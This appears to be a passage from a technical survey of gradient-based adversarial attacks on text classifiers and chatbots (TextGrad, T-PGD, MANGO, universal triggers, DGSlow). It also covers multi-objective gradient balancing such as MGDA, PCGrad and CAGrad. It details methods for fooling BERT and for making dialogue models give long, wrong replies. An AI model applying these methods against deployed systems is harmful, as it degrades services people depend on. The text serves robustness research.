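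TextGrad's attack loss is GBDA's with $\kappa = 0$, so it vanishes as soon as the label flips. The fluency loss is

$$\sum_i z_i \sum_j u_{ij}\,\bigl(\ell_{\text{mlm}}(s_{ij}) - \ell_{\text{mlm}}(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\ell_{\text{mlm}}$ measures how badly a token fits its context, $s_{ij}$ is the candidate and $x_i$ the original token. The objective has no similarity term. TextGrad protects the meaning with rules instead: it edits only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and uses a dictionary database to exclude antonyms.

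At every step, TextGrad draws 20 texts from its current probabilities and averages their gradients, so the victim model receives real words throughout the optimisation. Without this sampling, the success rate fell by 6 to 14 percentage points. At the end, it draws another 20 texts, discards those that fail to fool the victim and keeps the one with the lowest GPT-2 perplexity. If all 20 fail, it restarts from different values, up to ten times.

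This is a better way to get back to words than GBDA's because the final choice takes fluency into account, though it still ignores similarity. The fluency loss also has a flaw that appears only once actual words are chosen, because it penalizes each replacement separately. In "heavy rain", changing "heavy" to "pouring" is fine, and so is changing "rain" to "traffic", but making both changes produces "pouring traffic", and the loss adds no penalty for the combination. Choosing the most fluent of 20 draws will often avoid such a pair, but only if another draw also fools the victim model.

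On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, TextGrad fooled BERT on 93.5% of inputs at a perplexity of 266, compared with 85.7% and 314 for GBDA. On news stories, TextGrad succeeded about as often as BBA, a black-box attack that chooses its queries by Bayesian optimisation (74.5% against 74.7%), but its perplexity was about twice as high (303 against 147). When Hou and colleagues trained BERT on TextGrad's output, its accuracy under TextGrad's attack rose from 6% to 51%, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93% to 80%.

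Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, adapt a standard image attack instead of using probabilities. The attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps while staying within a fixed distance of the original. Their version, T-PGD, adds a small perturbation to the embeddings and runs the result through the lower layers of a BERT model. The output layer that BERT uses for filling gaps then converts the perturbed vectors into words.

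Most steps change no words, because a vector has to cross a boundary before the decoder returns a different token. T-PGD continues from the perturbed vector rather than from the embedding of the decoded word, so small steps can add up until the vector crosses a boundary. The gradients come from the attacker's own copy of BERT, and the victim model supplies only labels.

T-PGD maximises $L_1 + \beta L_2$, where $L_1$ is the classifier's error, $L_2$ is the error in reconstructing the original text and $\beta$ is negative. When Yuan and colleagues removed the second term, the success rate against BERT on film reviews rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity grew from 344 to 876. When they instead increased the magnitude of $\beta$, the success rate fell steadily, while similarity rose at first and then fell.

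The balance fails at this boundary because the losses apply to a vector that has only just crossed it, while the victim model receives a whole word, whose embedding may lie well beyond it. Antonyms are a particular danger because they occur in similar contexts and therefore have similar embeddings, so T-PGD has to filter them out. T-PGD decodes after every step and computes the similarity score of the resulting text, so a bad conversion wastes a step but does not spoil the final result. The decoder also introduces a trade-off, since decoding from a later layer gives higher similarity but a lower success rate. Yuan and colleagues chose layer 10 for film reviews, 11 for natural language inference and 7 for news.

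### Fixing one token at a time

In *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, Gaiński and Bałazy (2023) measured how much the loss rises when optimised text is converted back to words. They optimised the same three losses as GBDA, but without the random noise, and then converted every position to a real token at the same time. Before the conversion, this "naive" version had the lowest loss of any method they tried, but the conversion raised it sharply. GBDA reached a higher loss during optimisation, but its loss rose much less in the conversion because its noisy samples already resembled single tokens.

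Their own method, MANGO, converts one position at a time to a real token, then re-optimises the rest to compensate. It starts with the position whose probabilities are most spread out, on the grounds that converting it will do the most harm and should happen while many other positions can still adjust. It shortlists up to five tokens for that position, scoring each on its current probability and on whether the gradient indicates that switching to it would lower the loss. It then computes the full loss with each candidate in place, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and runs the optimiser again. It repeats this process until the whole text consists of real tokens.

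All the attacks in the following comparison use the same weights. The victim is a BERT news classifier. The texts come from its training set, and it classifies 99.6% of them correctly before the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Similarity score | Rise in perplexity | Added grammar errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 43.7% | 0.82 | 67% | 0.13 |
| GBDA | 12.9% | 0.72 | 241% | 0.17 |
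| MANGO | 2.7% | 0.78 | 30% | 0.10 |

The naive version has the highest similarity, so on these texts the conversion mainly reduced its attack success. On long film reviews it did worse than MANGO on all these measures, with a 288% rise in perplexity against MANGO's 59%. Since the three methods minimise the same weighted sum, the differences come from how they search and how they convert the result back to words, which can evidently matter as much as the weights.

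MANGO does not beat the other attacks in every test. GBDA reduced a Yelp review classifier's accuracy to 4.5%, while MANGO reduced it to 8.5%. On the long film reviews, BAE left accuracy at 0.2%, slightly below MANGO's 0.3%, and kept similarity much higher, at 0.95 compared with 0.88, though it had no access to gradients. Gaiński and Bałazy point out that BAE stops as soon as the label flips, which keeps the text close to the original. GBDA and MANGO continue past that point to build a margin, and usually leave the victim model much more confident in its mistake. This difference explains part of the gap in similarity, and suggests that building a margin sacrifices a lot of similarity if the attacker only needs an error.

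A low loss still doesn't guarantee a valid example. One news item, labelled "business", says that Brazil's new bankruptcy law should reduce business and credit costs. MANGO turned it into an item about "golf reform" and elections laws that should reduce spending and maintenance costs. The victim labelled this "world" with 99% confidence, and a reader might well agree, yet the pair's similarity score was above 0.9. MANGO had closed the gap between blends and words, but the encoder's error remained, and no method of optimisation can remove that.

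### Universal triggers

The attacks described so far build a new text for each input. A universal trigger is a word or short phrase that misleads a model when placed in front of many different inputs. The attacker searches for it once, over a whole set of texts. Preserving meaning is harder here because the same words must not change the correct label of any text.

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a fact-checking model that decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. To find a one-word trigger, they used the gradient to estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would lower the attack loss. The best triggers were often words like "nothing" and "nobody". Putting "nobody" in front of a true claim can make the claim false, and the model is then right to say that the evidence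 refutes it.

They therefore added a second loss, from a model trained to rate the similarity of two sentences on a scale up to 5. The search picks the word $w$ that minimises

$$(e_w - e_\alpha)\cdot\nabla L + (o_w - o_\alpha)\cdot\nabla L',$$

where $\alpha$ is the current trigger, $e$ and $o$ are the word embeddings in the fact-checker and the similarity model, and $L$ and $L'$ are the attack and similarity losses. Both terms have a weight of 1, although they come from different models and there is no reason to expect them to be on the same scale.

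The extra loss raised similarity in five of the six ways to turn one of the three labels into another, and the number of negation words among the 18 leading triggers dropped from eight to one. But the attack became weaker. The fact-checker's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification, was 0.866 without triggers, 0.602 with triggers found using the attack loss alone, and 0.763 with triggers found using both losses. The largest change, from 0.060 to 0.702, was for claims that the evidence supports and the attacker wants the model to call refuted.

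Not all of that 0.642 reflects attack success lost to faithfulness. Much of the original success probably came from negations, which made "refuted" the correct answer, so those cases were not adversarial examples. Faithfulness probably still weakened the attack somewhat, since F1 also rose in the other five directions, and in one of them similarity fell slightly as well. Wright's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, includes a chapter on the same experiments.

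A bare trigger also reads badly, however well it preserves the label, so Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a new claim from the evidence and a list of triggers. With triggers from the attack loss alone, the fact-checker's F1 on these claims was 0.534, and annotators rated the claims' quality 4.33 on average. With triggers from both losses, the F1 was 0.635 and the average rating was 4.63.

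Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried to make the trigger readable. An earlier method had produced phrases such as "zoning tapping fiennes" for attacking a classifier of film reviews. They used the same gradient-based search, which proposes 100 candidate words for each of three positions, but allowed only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. They also subtracted a multiple of the trigger's GPT-2 perplexity from the classifier's loss, which the attacker tries to raise. At each stage, they kept the five best partial phrases instead of one.

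Their triggers reduced the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to 0.04, and on negative reviews from 0.89 to 0.12. The earlier method reached 0.09 in both directions when they ran it, so making the triggers readable seems to have weakened the attack only a little. But one of the new triggers is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and a classifier that labels a favourable review negative when it starts with these words has not obviously made a mistake. The loss does not measure whether the trigger changes the review's meaning, and a strongly worded opinion is both fluent and effective.

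Perplexity is awkward to add to a classifier's loss. The loss ranged from 0 to 5 and the perplexity from 0 to 100,000, so Arockiaraj and colleagues multiplied the perplexity by 0.00005 to bring it into the same range. With that weight, a trigger with a perplexity of 2,000 scores only 0.09 worse than one with a perplexity of 200, so the term barely distinguishes between triggers unless their perplexity is extremely high. Taking the logarithm of the perplexity first, as GBDA in effect does, would have avoided this.

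Arockiaraj and colleagues then trained the classifier on reviews with triggers attached, generating new triggers after each round. They report in their summary that accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48, but their results table lists the starting accuracy as 0.03. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84, although adversarial training often lowers it. Training only on reviews with triggers gave the best results. Since the triggers always came first and carried the wrong sentiment, the classifier may simply have learned to discount the opening words.

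### What fixed weights cannot do

This approach is still in use. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies GBDA's combination of Gumbel-softmax samples, a fluency loss and a BERTScore loss to questions about images, with a fixed weight for each faithfulness loss. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) use GBDA as a baseline for attacking models that outline the object a query describes in an image. They observe that GBDA can only substitute tokens, which limits how far it can rephrase a query. Their own method searches over a vector for the whole sentence and decodes a new sentence from it, but its objective is still a sum with a fixed weight on similarity.

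The mismatch in scale between the losses can depend on the length of the text. GBDA's fluency loss adds up over tokens, while its BERTScore loss does not grow with length. In a 40-token text, a rise in perplexity from 50 to 60 adds about 7 to the total loss. A fall in BERTScore recall from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 2 if $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ is 20, and 20 if it is 200. The change in fluency therefore adds more than three times as much as the change in meaning at the lower weight, and about a third as much at the higher weight. In a 200-token review, the same rise in perplexity adds 36, so weights that suit headlines will put five times as much emphasis on fluency in long reviews.

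The losses also change during a run. Once the attack loss reaches zero, only the faithfulness losses move the text. They tend to pull it back towards the original until the lead drops below the margin, and then the attack's gradient returns at full strength. Hou and colleagues regard this switching as an advantage, and they are right that without the cut-off the attack loss would keep damaging the text for no benefit. But because of the switching, the weights describe the balance between the goals only while the attack is failing.

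The loss weights also need tuning. Hou and colleagues ran GBDA with $\lambda_{\text{sim}} = 50$ on two datasets but needed 200 on the others, because lower values gave very poor texts. Gaiński and Bałazy used 20 on most of their datasets, 10 on Yelp, and 80 for a version of MANGO that estimates gradients from the victim's outputs. These values vary by a factor of twenty for nominally the same loss. With Hou and colleagues' settings, GBDA's perplexity differed widely even between two datasets of short texts, at 314 on film reviews and 1,473 on a question-answering dataset.

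A weighted sum of the losses misses some good compromises whatever the weights, so more tuning would not solve everything. Putting the losses on a common scale does not determine how the text will change either, because the optimiser responds to how steeply each loss changes, not to its value. Two losses of equal size can have gradients of very different lengths, and the longer gradient can then largely determine the step.

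## Balancing the gradients of competing goals

A weighted sum merges the goals' gradients before each step, so a step can harm one of the goals. Gradient balancing keeps the gradients separate and computes the joint step from them. It has to handle two problems. In gradient conflict, two gradients point in opposing directions, so their dot product is negative. In gradient domination, one gradient is so much larger or smaller than another that it distorts the joint step.

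The main methods for balancing gradients come from multi-task learning, where they add a fair amount of computation because each goal's gradient takes another backward pass through the shared network. They add much less to a text attack, because the victim model, the similarity encoder and the language model are separate networks, and even a weighted sum of the goals requires a backward pass through each.

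### Three ways to combine two gradients

Suppose an attacker can adjust only two numbers. The attack loss falls fastest in the direction $a = (3, 1)$ and the meaning loss in the direction $m = (-1, 1)$, which are the negative gradients of the two losses. A small step $d$ lowers the attack loss in proportion to $a \cdot d$ and the meaning loss in proportion to $m \cdot d$, so these dot products measure the gain on each goal. The two directions conflict, since $a \cdot m = -3 + 1 = -2$. If the attacker adds them, the step is $(2, 2)$, which gives a gain of $6 + 2 = 8$ on the attack and $-2 + 2 = 0$ on meaning.

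MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, steps along the shortest vector that it can make by averaging the gradients. Sener and Koltun credit Jean-Antoine Désidéri with the proof that this vector is either zero, in which case the point is Pareto-stationary, or a direction that improves every goal. With two goals, the proof takes a few lines. Write the average as

$$d = w\,a + (1-w)\,m, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1.$$

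As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the tip of $d$ moves along the straight line from $m$ to $a$. The vector is shortest where it meets that line at a right angle, so that $d \cdot (a - m) = 0$. Solving for the weight gives

$$w = \frac{m \cdot (m - a)}{\lVert a - m \rVert^2}.$$

If the result lies outside the range from 0 to 1, MGDA uses the nearer end. Otherwise, the right angle implies that $a \cdot d = m \cdot d$, so both goals gain the same amount, $\lVert d \rVert^2$, which cannot be negative. In the example, $a - m = (4, 0)$ and $w = 4/16 = 0.25$, so the step is $0.25\,(3, 1) + 0.75\,(-1, 1) = (0, 1)$, and each goal gains 1.

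Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, took a lighter approach. Their method, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone unless they conflict. If they do, it removes from each one the component that points against the other:

$$a' = a - \frac{a \cdot m}{\lVert m \rVert^2}\,m = (2, 2), \qquad m' = m - \frac{m \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\,a = (-0.4, 1.2).$$

The summed step is $(1.6, 3.2)$, which gains 8 for the attack and 1.6 for the meaning. The attack gains more because, with two conflicting goals, each goal's gain is proportional to the squared length of its gradient, which is 10 for the attack and 2 for the meaning. With three goals, PCGrad removes conflicts one at a time in random order, so removing a conflict with grammar may bring back some of the conflict with meaning.

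Yu and colleagues point out that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself. If the attacker wants to lower the sum of the losses, the summed gradient is the right direction for a small enough step. They argue that conflict does damage when two other conditions are also present: the gradients differ greatly in length, and the losses curve sharply. A step of realistic size then helps the dominant goal less, and harms the other goal more, than their gradients indicate.

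They also give conditions under which one PCGrad step lowers the sum at least as far as an ordinary step. One of them compares the cosine of the angle between the gradients with a measure of how similar their lengths are,

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert m \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert m \rVert^2},$$

and requires the cosine to be no greater than $-\Phi$. In the example the cosine is −0.45 and $\Phi$ is 0.75, so the condition fails. If the attack direction were ten times longer, $\Phi$ would be 0.09 and the condition would hold. The remaining conditions require high curvature and a large enough step.

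Both methods can stop in an awkward place. MGDA accepts any Pareto-stationary point, including one where the attack has barely begun, and PCGrad can also stop far from the best value of the sum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed CAGrad to keep the average loss as the main objective. Let $g_0$ be the average of the improvement directions. CAGrad solves

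$$\max_d\; \min(a \cdot d,\; m \cdot d) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert.$$

The method chooses the step near the average that most helps the worst-off goal. The constant $c$ sets how far the step may be from the average. With $c = 0$, the step is the ordinary average, and as $c$ becomes very large, its direction approaches MGDA's.

In the example, $g_0 = (1, 1)$ and meaning is the worst-off goal. With $c = 0.5$, CAGrad starts at $g_0$, moves half the length of $g_0$ in the direction of $m$, and arrives at $(0.5, 1.5)$. The attack gains 3 and meaning gains 1. With $c = 0.9$, the step is $(0.1, 1.9)$, which is almost in MGDA's direction, and the attack gains 2.2 and meaning 1.8.

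Liu and colleagues proved that CAGrad with $c$ below 1 converges to a stationary point of the average loss. This makes the outcome of the search less dependent on where it starts, but it also means the attacker is ultimately minimising a weighted sum again, with equal weights. In a two-variable test problem, ordinary gradient descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad reached the Pareto-optimal set from all five.

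### When one gradient dominates

Multiplying the attack loss by ten changes only its units. The attack direction becomes $(30, 10)$, and its MGDA weight falls from 0.25 to $22/1042$, or about 0.02. The step is now about $(-0.35, 1.19)$. Both goals still make equal gains of 1.54, but the attack's gain is in the new units and is only 0.15 in the old ones.

MGDA therefore favours the goal with the smaller gradient, whereas a plain sum favours the one with the larger. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists this sensitivity to scale among the method's limitations. It can be especially harmful late in a search, when the goal with the smallest gradient may need the least work.

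Two recent fixes come from research on training language models for several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each gradient by its length raised to a power $p$ before finding the shortest weighted average. With $p = 1$, every gradient has length one. If there are only two goals, their weights are then always equal, and the step bisects the angle between the gradients whatever units the goals are measured in.

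The table compares the methods on the example. Every step has length one and the attack's gain is always in the original units, so the gains are comparable.

| Method | Attack gain | Meaning gain | Attack gain, attack loss × 10 | Meaning gain, attack loss × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 2.83 | 0.00 | 3.16 | −0.58 |
| PCGrad | 2.24 | 0.45 | 2.77 | 0.06 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 2.68 | 0.14 |
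| MGDA on unit-length gradients | 1.66 | 0.74 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.24 |

PCGrad and CAGrad keep the larger gradient from harming the meaning, but that gradient still determines almost the whole step. Only the version that scales each gradient to unit length is unaffected by the change of units.

GAPO also allows $p = 2$, which makes a long gradient short and a short one long. When two goals conflict, this gives the same direction as PCGrad, so it overshoots and favours the larger gradient. Neither power was clearly better in the experiments. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on two datasets, computing the gradients for its last layer only to save memory. On the first dataset, the average of the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores was 6.64 with MGDA, 7.70 with $p = 1$ and 7.24 with $p = 2$. On the second, the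 averages were 9.56, 11.19 and 11.23.

Normalising gradients to unit length also loses information, because a goal that is nearly met counts as much as one that has hardly improved. *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) instead divides each gradient by its current loss. The ratio of loss to gradient length roughly estimates how far a goal is from its optimum, so distant goals receive more weight. The method then applies these weights to the original gradients.

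Their test problem shows why this might help. One loss is a shallow bowl and the other is a steep circular valley, and both reach their minimum at the same point. Plain MGDA descended into the valley, where the steep loss's gradient vanished. It then stalled because it gave nearly all the weight to that loss, which was already satisfied. MGDA-Decoupled reached the shared minimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for unit-length gradients and 1,201 for equal fixed weights.

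However, because the method applies its weights to the original gradients, it no longer guarantees that every goal improves. Suppose the attack loss is 10 with direction $(30, 10)$, and the meaning loss is 1 with direction $(-1, 1)$. Dividing each direction by its loss gives $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Applying these weights to the original directions gives the step $(6.75, 3.25)$. The dot product of this step with the meaning direction is $-3.5$, so the step works against the meaning goal.

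The improvements on real language models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model for four goals and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with reference answers. Only MGDA-Decoupled significantly raised the overall margin of wins over losses, by 2.3 percentage points. On helpfulness, it won 56.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.3% for equal weights. On a smaller Qwen model, unit-length gradients did better than MGDA-Decoupled on three of the four goals.

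In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the plain average in CAGrad with weights chosen by the user. They found that CAGrad's correction could then favour the goal the user cared about less too strongly, so their version caps each goal's share of the correction at the user's weight for that goal. An attacker who values meaning above attack strength, or the reverse, would need a similar method, since basic MGDA and PCGrad have no setting for preferences.

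### DGSlow: wrong answers and long answers

The clearest use of gradient balancing in a text attack is DGSlow, an attack on chatbots introduced in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). The attacker can reword the user's latest message but not the earlier conversation, which limits how much any edit can affect the reply. Li and colleagues noticed that edits that lengthened the reply also tended to make it less relevant, so they aimed to increase the reply's length as well as its error.

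The first loss is the log-likelihood that the chatbot assigns to a reference reply. Lowering it makes the expected answer less probable. The second combines length and meaning:

$$L_{\text{stop}} = L_{\text{eos}} + \beta\,\max\bigl(0,\; \epsilon - \rho(x, x')\bigr).$$

Here $L_{\text{eos}}$ falls as the chatbot becomes less likely to end its reply, and $\rho$ is the similarity score between the original and altered messages. The penalty, whose weight $\beta$ is fixed at 1, disappears once $\rho$ exceeds $\epsilon = 0.7$.

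DGSlow balances two attack goals, making the model's answers wrong and making them long. It does not balance attack success against faithfulness, because the meaning penalty is a term with a fixed weight in one of the two losses, as in a weighted sum, and no loss measures grammar.

At each iteration, DGSlow computes the gradients of both losses with respect to the word embeddings and combines them in the same way as MGDA. But it doesn't move the text along the combined gradient. It averages the gradient over the dimensions of each word's embedding and uses the result to rank the words by importance. (This is a crude measure, because large positive and negative components can cancel.) The search then goes as follows:

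1. BERT proposes 50 replacements for each word it is to change, and a dictionary database filters out antonyms.
2. A grammar checker and a sentence encoder discard candidates with too many errors or a similarity of 0.7 or less.
3. The program scores each remaining message by the length of the chatbot's reply divided by the summed probabilities of the reference reply's tokens.
4. It keeps two messages and repeats the process, for at most five changed words.

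Early iterations keep the two highest-scoring messages. Later ones choose at random if the candidates are still close to the original, so that the search doesn't converge too soon. With an average similarity of 0.9, for instance, the program would keep the highest-scoring messages in the first three iterations and choose randomly in the last two.

Li and colleagues tested DGSlow on 100 conversations from each of four dialogue datasets, against small versions of the language models DialoGPT, BART and T5. It had the highest success rate of six attacks in all twelve combinations of dataset and model, ranging from 48.0% to 98.4%. In nine of them it also had the highest similarity or tied for it. Against DialoGPT on the Blended Skill Talk dataset, it succeeded on 71.4% of messages with a similarity of 0.90. NMTSloth, an attack that aims only for long outputs, succeeded on 55.4% with a similarity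 of 0.78. The average reply grew from 16 tokens to 26.

The definition of success is generous. A message counts if its similarity to the original exceeds 0.7 and the reply's average overlap with the reference falls by any amount. In one example, the user writes about cooking salmon, and DGSlow changes "some" rosemary to "little" rosemary, which nearly reverses the meaning. The chatbot had answered that it was not a big fish fan, but after the change it called the dish wonderful and asked about side dishes, which is arguably the better reply. Casual conversation has no single correct answer, so a departure from the reference need not be an error, and Li and colleagues did not ask people to judge the replies.

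One of the baseline results also contradicts the definition. NMTSloth has a success rate of 95.7% against BART on PersonaChat, but an average similarity of 0.58. If 95.7% of its messages had a similarity above 0.7, the average could not be below 0.62 even if the rest scored −1. The similarity requirement may not have applied to the baselines, in which case the success rates understate DGSlow's advantage.

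The ablations come closest to isolating the effect of balancing. All of them use BART as the victim.

| Version | Blended Skill Talk | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | EmpatheticDialogues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice of candidates | 30.3% | 61.2% | 30.9% | 52.5% |
| Neither balancing nor the combined score | 46.3% | 88.3% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Combined score only | 48.3% | 90.2% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
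| Balancing only | 46.3% | 92.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% |
| Full DGSlow | 48.0% | 96.6% | 56.6% | 98.4% |

Adding balancing to the combined score raised the success rate by six to eight percentage points on three datasets and lowered it slightly on the fourth. But the versions without balancing use only the gradient of $L_{\text{stop}}$ instead of two gradients, so the comparison cannot show whether MGDA's weights are better than fixed weights. A plain sum of the two losses might have ranked the words in much the same way. The choice of candidates mattered far more than balancing or the combined score, since selecting candidates at random lowered the success rate by 16 to 37 points relative to the version with neither addition.

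Li and colleagues also tested the messages on models other than the ones they were written for, and the messages succeeded 47% to 67% of the time on EmpatheticDialogues. Random selection succeeded 52.5% of the time against BART on the same dataset, so these results are weak evidence that the attacks transfer.

### Conflict or domination?

The right method for an attack depends on whether one goal's gradient dominates or the gradients conflict. PCGrad doesn't correct domination unless the gradients also conflict. Equalising the gradients' lengths doesn't help when they point in exactly opposite directions. Two experiments on images measured the gradients directly and came to different conclusions.

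Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, trained a network to generate realistic-looking images that fooled a classifier, using one loss for realism and another for the attack. At each training step, they computed the cosine between the two losses' gradients. When training started from random weights, the cosine drifted towards −1, so almost any change that helped the attack made the images less realistic. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions would rarely have a cosine above 0.001 or below −0.001.

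No method of combining gradients can do much at that point. When the cosine is exactly −1, MGDA's shortest vector is zero, and PCGrad's projections remove both gradients. CAGrad would keep moving only by favouring one goal at the other's expense. Dunn and colleagues had more success by changing where the search began. They trained the generator on realism alone before introducing the attack, and the gradients conflicted much less.

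They also reshaped the losses, so that a goal counts for less once it is good enough. Each loss $l$ passes through the function

$$s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0, \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the program minimises the product of the two results. When the attack has not succeeded, its loss is positive and the function has a slope of 1. When the attack has succeeded by a margin of 3, the slope is only 0.05, so pushing the classifier further into error earns almost nothing. The product also gives each gradient a factor that depends on the other loss, which makes the weights change during training.

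In the same experiment, the attack loss dominated the realism loss. The share of images that fooled the classifier rose quickly to nearly 100%, while the images became visibly unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues responded by using only the realism loss in a random subset of the steps. The finished images were handwritten digits, and people saw the intended digit in 80% of those that had fooled a robust classifier.

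Bui and colleagues found no such conflict when they attacked several image classifiers with one perturbation. The average cosines between the gradients of four networks were between 0.34 and 0.44, so a change that fooled one network usually helped to fool the others. However, EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, while the other three averaged between 4.29 and 7.35. MGDA gave EfficientNet 53% of the weight, and as a result the attack fooled EfficientNet on 56% of images but GoogLeNet on only 37%.

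The attack was repeated on four ResNet18 networks, whose gradients had similar lengths. The table gives the share of images for which a single perturbation fooled all four.

| Method | Four different networks | Four ResNet18 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| MGDA | 25.2% | 32.5% |
| PCGrad | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| CAGrad | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| TA-MOO | 38.0% | 41.0% |

MGDA did worse than equal weights where one gradient was much smaller than the rest, and better where the gradients were similar in size. PCGrad did almost exactly as well as equal weights, which would be expected if the gradients seldom conflict, because PCGrad only changes gradients that do.

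TA-MOO, Bui and colleagues' own method, shifts weight to the networks not yet fooled by adding a penalty to MGDA's calculation. Suppose the perturbation has already fooled $s$ of the $m$ networks. The penalty is

$$\lambda\left[\sum_{i \text{ fooled}} w_i^2 + \frac{1}{m-s}\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \text{ not fooled}} w_i\Bigr)^2\right],$$

with $\lambda = 100$ in most experiments. The large gain over the other methods suggests that knowing when to stop working on a goal can be worth more than a careful compromise between gradients. (Part of MGDA's trouble may lie in how Bui and colleagues computed its weights. They used a few steps of an approximate solver, which they acknowledge copes badly with extreme differences in length. With two goals, the exact formula avoids this.)

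The difference may come from the kinds of goals involved. Fooling four classifiers means repeating one task, and image classifiers often share weaknesses. Dunn and colleagues' goals, realism and error, are different tasks that can conflict, because damaging an image is an easy way to get it misclassified. If so, attack success and faithfulness in text should behave like realism and error.

The kind of goals can't be the whole explanation, though, because Dunn and colleagues reduced the conflict between the same two goals just by starting from a generator that already made realistic images. The experiments also differed in that Dunn and colleagues took gradients with respect to a generator's weights, while Bui and colleagues took them with respect to the pixels of one image.

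In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) found that parts of a single attack goal can also conflict. They designed a small sticker that disrupts a robot when it comes into view of the robot's wrist camera. The robot's controller, a model called π0, starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over ten steps. Stickers aimed at the first step alone made 99.8% of otherwise successful tasks fail, compared with 77.5% for stickers aimed at the first three. Tae and Lee had expected that targeting several steps would make the sticker more effective.

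The cause appears to be conflict. The gradients for the first and last steps had a cosine of about −0.35. To measure how much the gradients cancel, Tae and Lee divided the length of their sum by the sum of their lengths. The result is 1 if they all agree and 0 if they cancel completely. (For the attack and meaning directions in the example, it is 0.62.) They then applied PCGrad:

| Steps attacked | Ratio before PCGrad | Ratio after | Success with plain sum | Success with PCGrad |
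| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 92% | 100% |
| First 5 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 77% | 100% |
| All 10 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 14.9% | 30.9% |

This is the most direct evidence here that removing conflict can strengthen an attack. The three-step figures need some caution, because plain sums achieved 92% in this comparison but averaged 77.5% in the main experiments, where results varied widely between runs. PCGrad also recovered only part of the loss when the attack covered all ten steps. Attacking the first step alone took less computation and was still more effective than using PCGrad on all ten, but an attacker who needs a faithful text can't drop the faithfulness goal as this attack drops the other steps.

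### What carries over to text

The formulas apply to any differentiable losses that share the same variables, so an attacker could use them on GBDA's table of token probabilities. The original text is the most natural starting point, but the meaning loss is already at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero if the loss is smooth. MGDA would give that gradient all the weight and never move. Starting close to the original, as GBDA does, would probably leave a small meaning gradient, which MGDA would still give most of the weight. Scaling the gradient to unit length would avoid that, but would also magnify any random noise in it. PCGrad, and CAGrad with $c$ below 1, would still follow the attack gradient away from the original.

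A similarity threshold causes the same problem throughout the search. If the meaning loss is zero whenever the similarity exceeds 0.8, its gradient is zero at every acceptable text, and MGDA stops at the first one it reaches. DGSlow avoids this by adding its meaning penalty to the length loss, whose gradient usually isn't zero.

TA-MOO's rule looks better suited to thresholds because it sets aside goals the text has already met. But Bui and colleagues tested it on gradients that mostly agreed. In the two-goal example, suppose the attack already succeeds but the text doesn't yet meet the meaning goal. With $\lambda = 100$, the attack's weight drops to about 0.02 and the step is roughly $(-0.93, 1)$. The attack's gain is −1.78, so it may soon fail again, and the program would then switch back. Unless some text near the boundary satisfies both goals, TA-MOO would cause the same switching as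 GBDA's cut-off attack loss.

Dividing by the loss, as MGDA-Decoupled does, is also poorly suited to text. It assumes that the best possible loss is zero, but ordinary prose with a perplexity of 50 has a log-perplexity of 3.9. Fluent text would therefore be treated as far from optimal, and grammar would get too much weight. The division also fails if the attack loss reaches zero.

The rule that converts a gradient into a step can undo the balancing too. Bui et al. and Tae and Lee both use only the sign of each component, which is common in attacks on images. PCGrad's step of $(1.6, 3.2)$ then becomes $(1, 1)$, which does not improve meaning preservation, just as with the plain sum. PCGrad evidently still helped Tae and Lee, but its guarantee for two goals no longer holds. In text, converting back to words can also undo the balancing.

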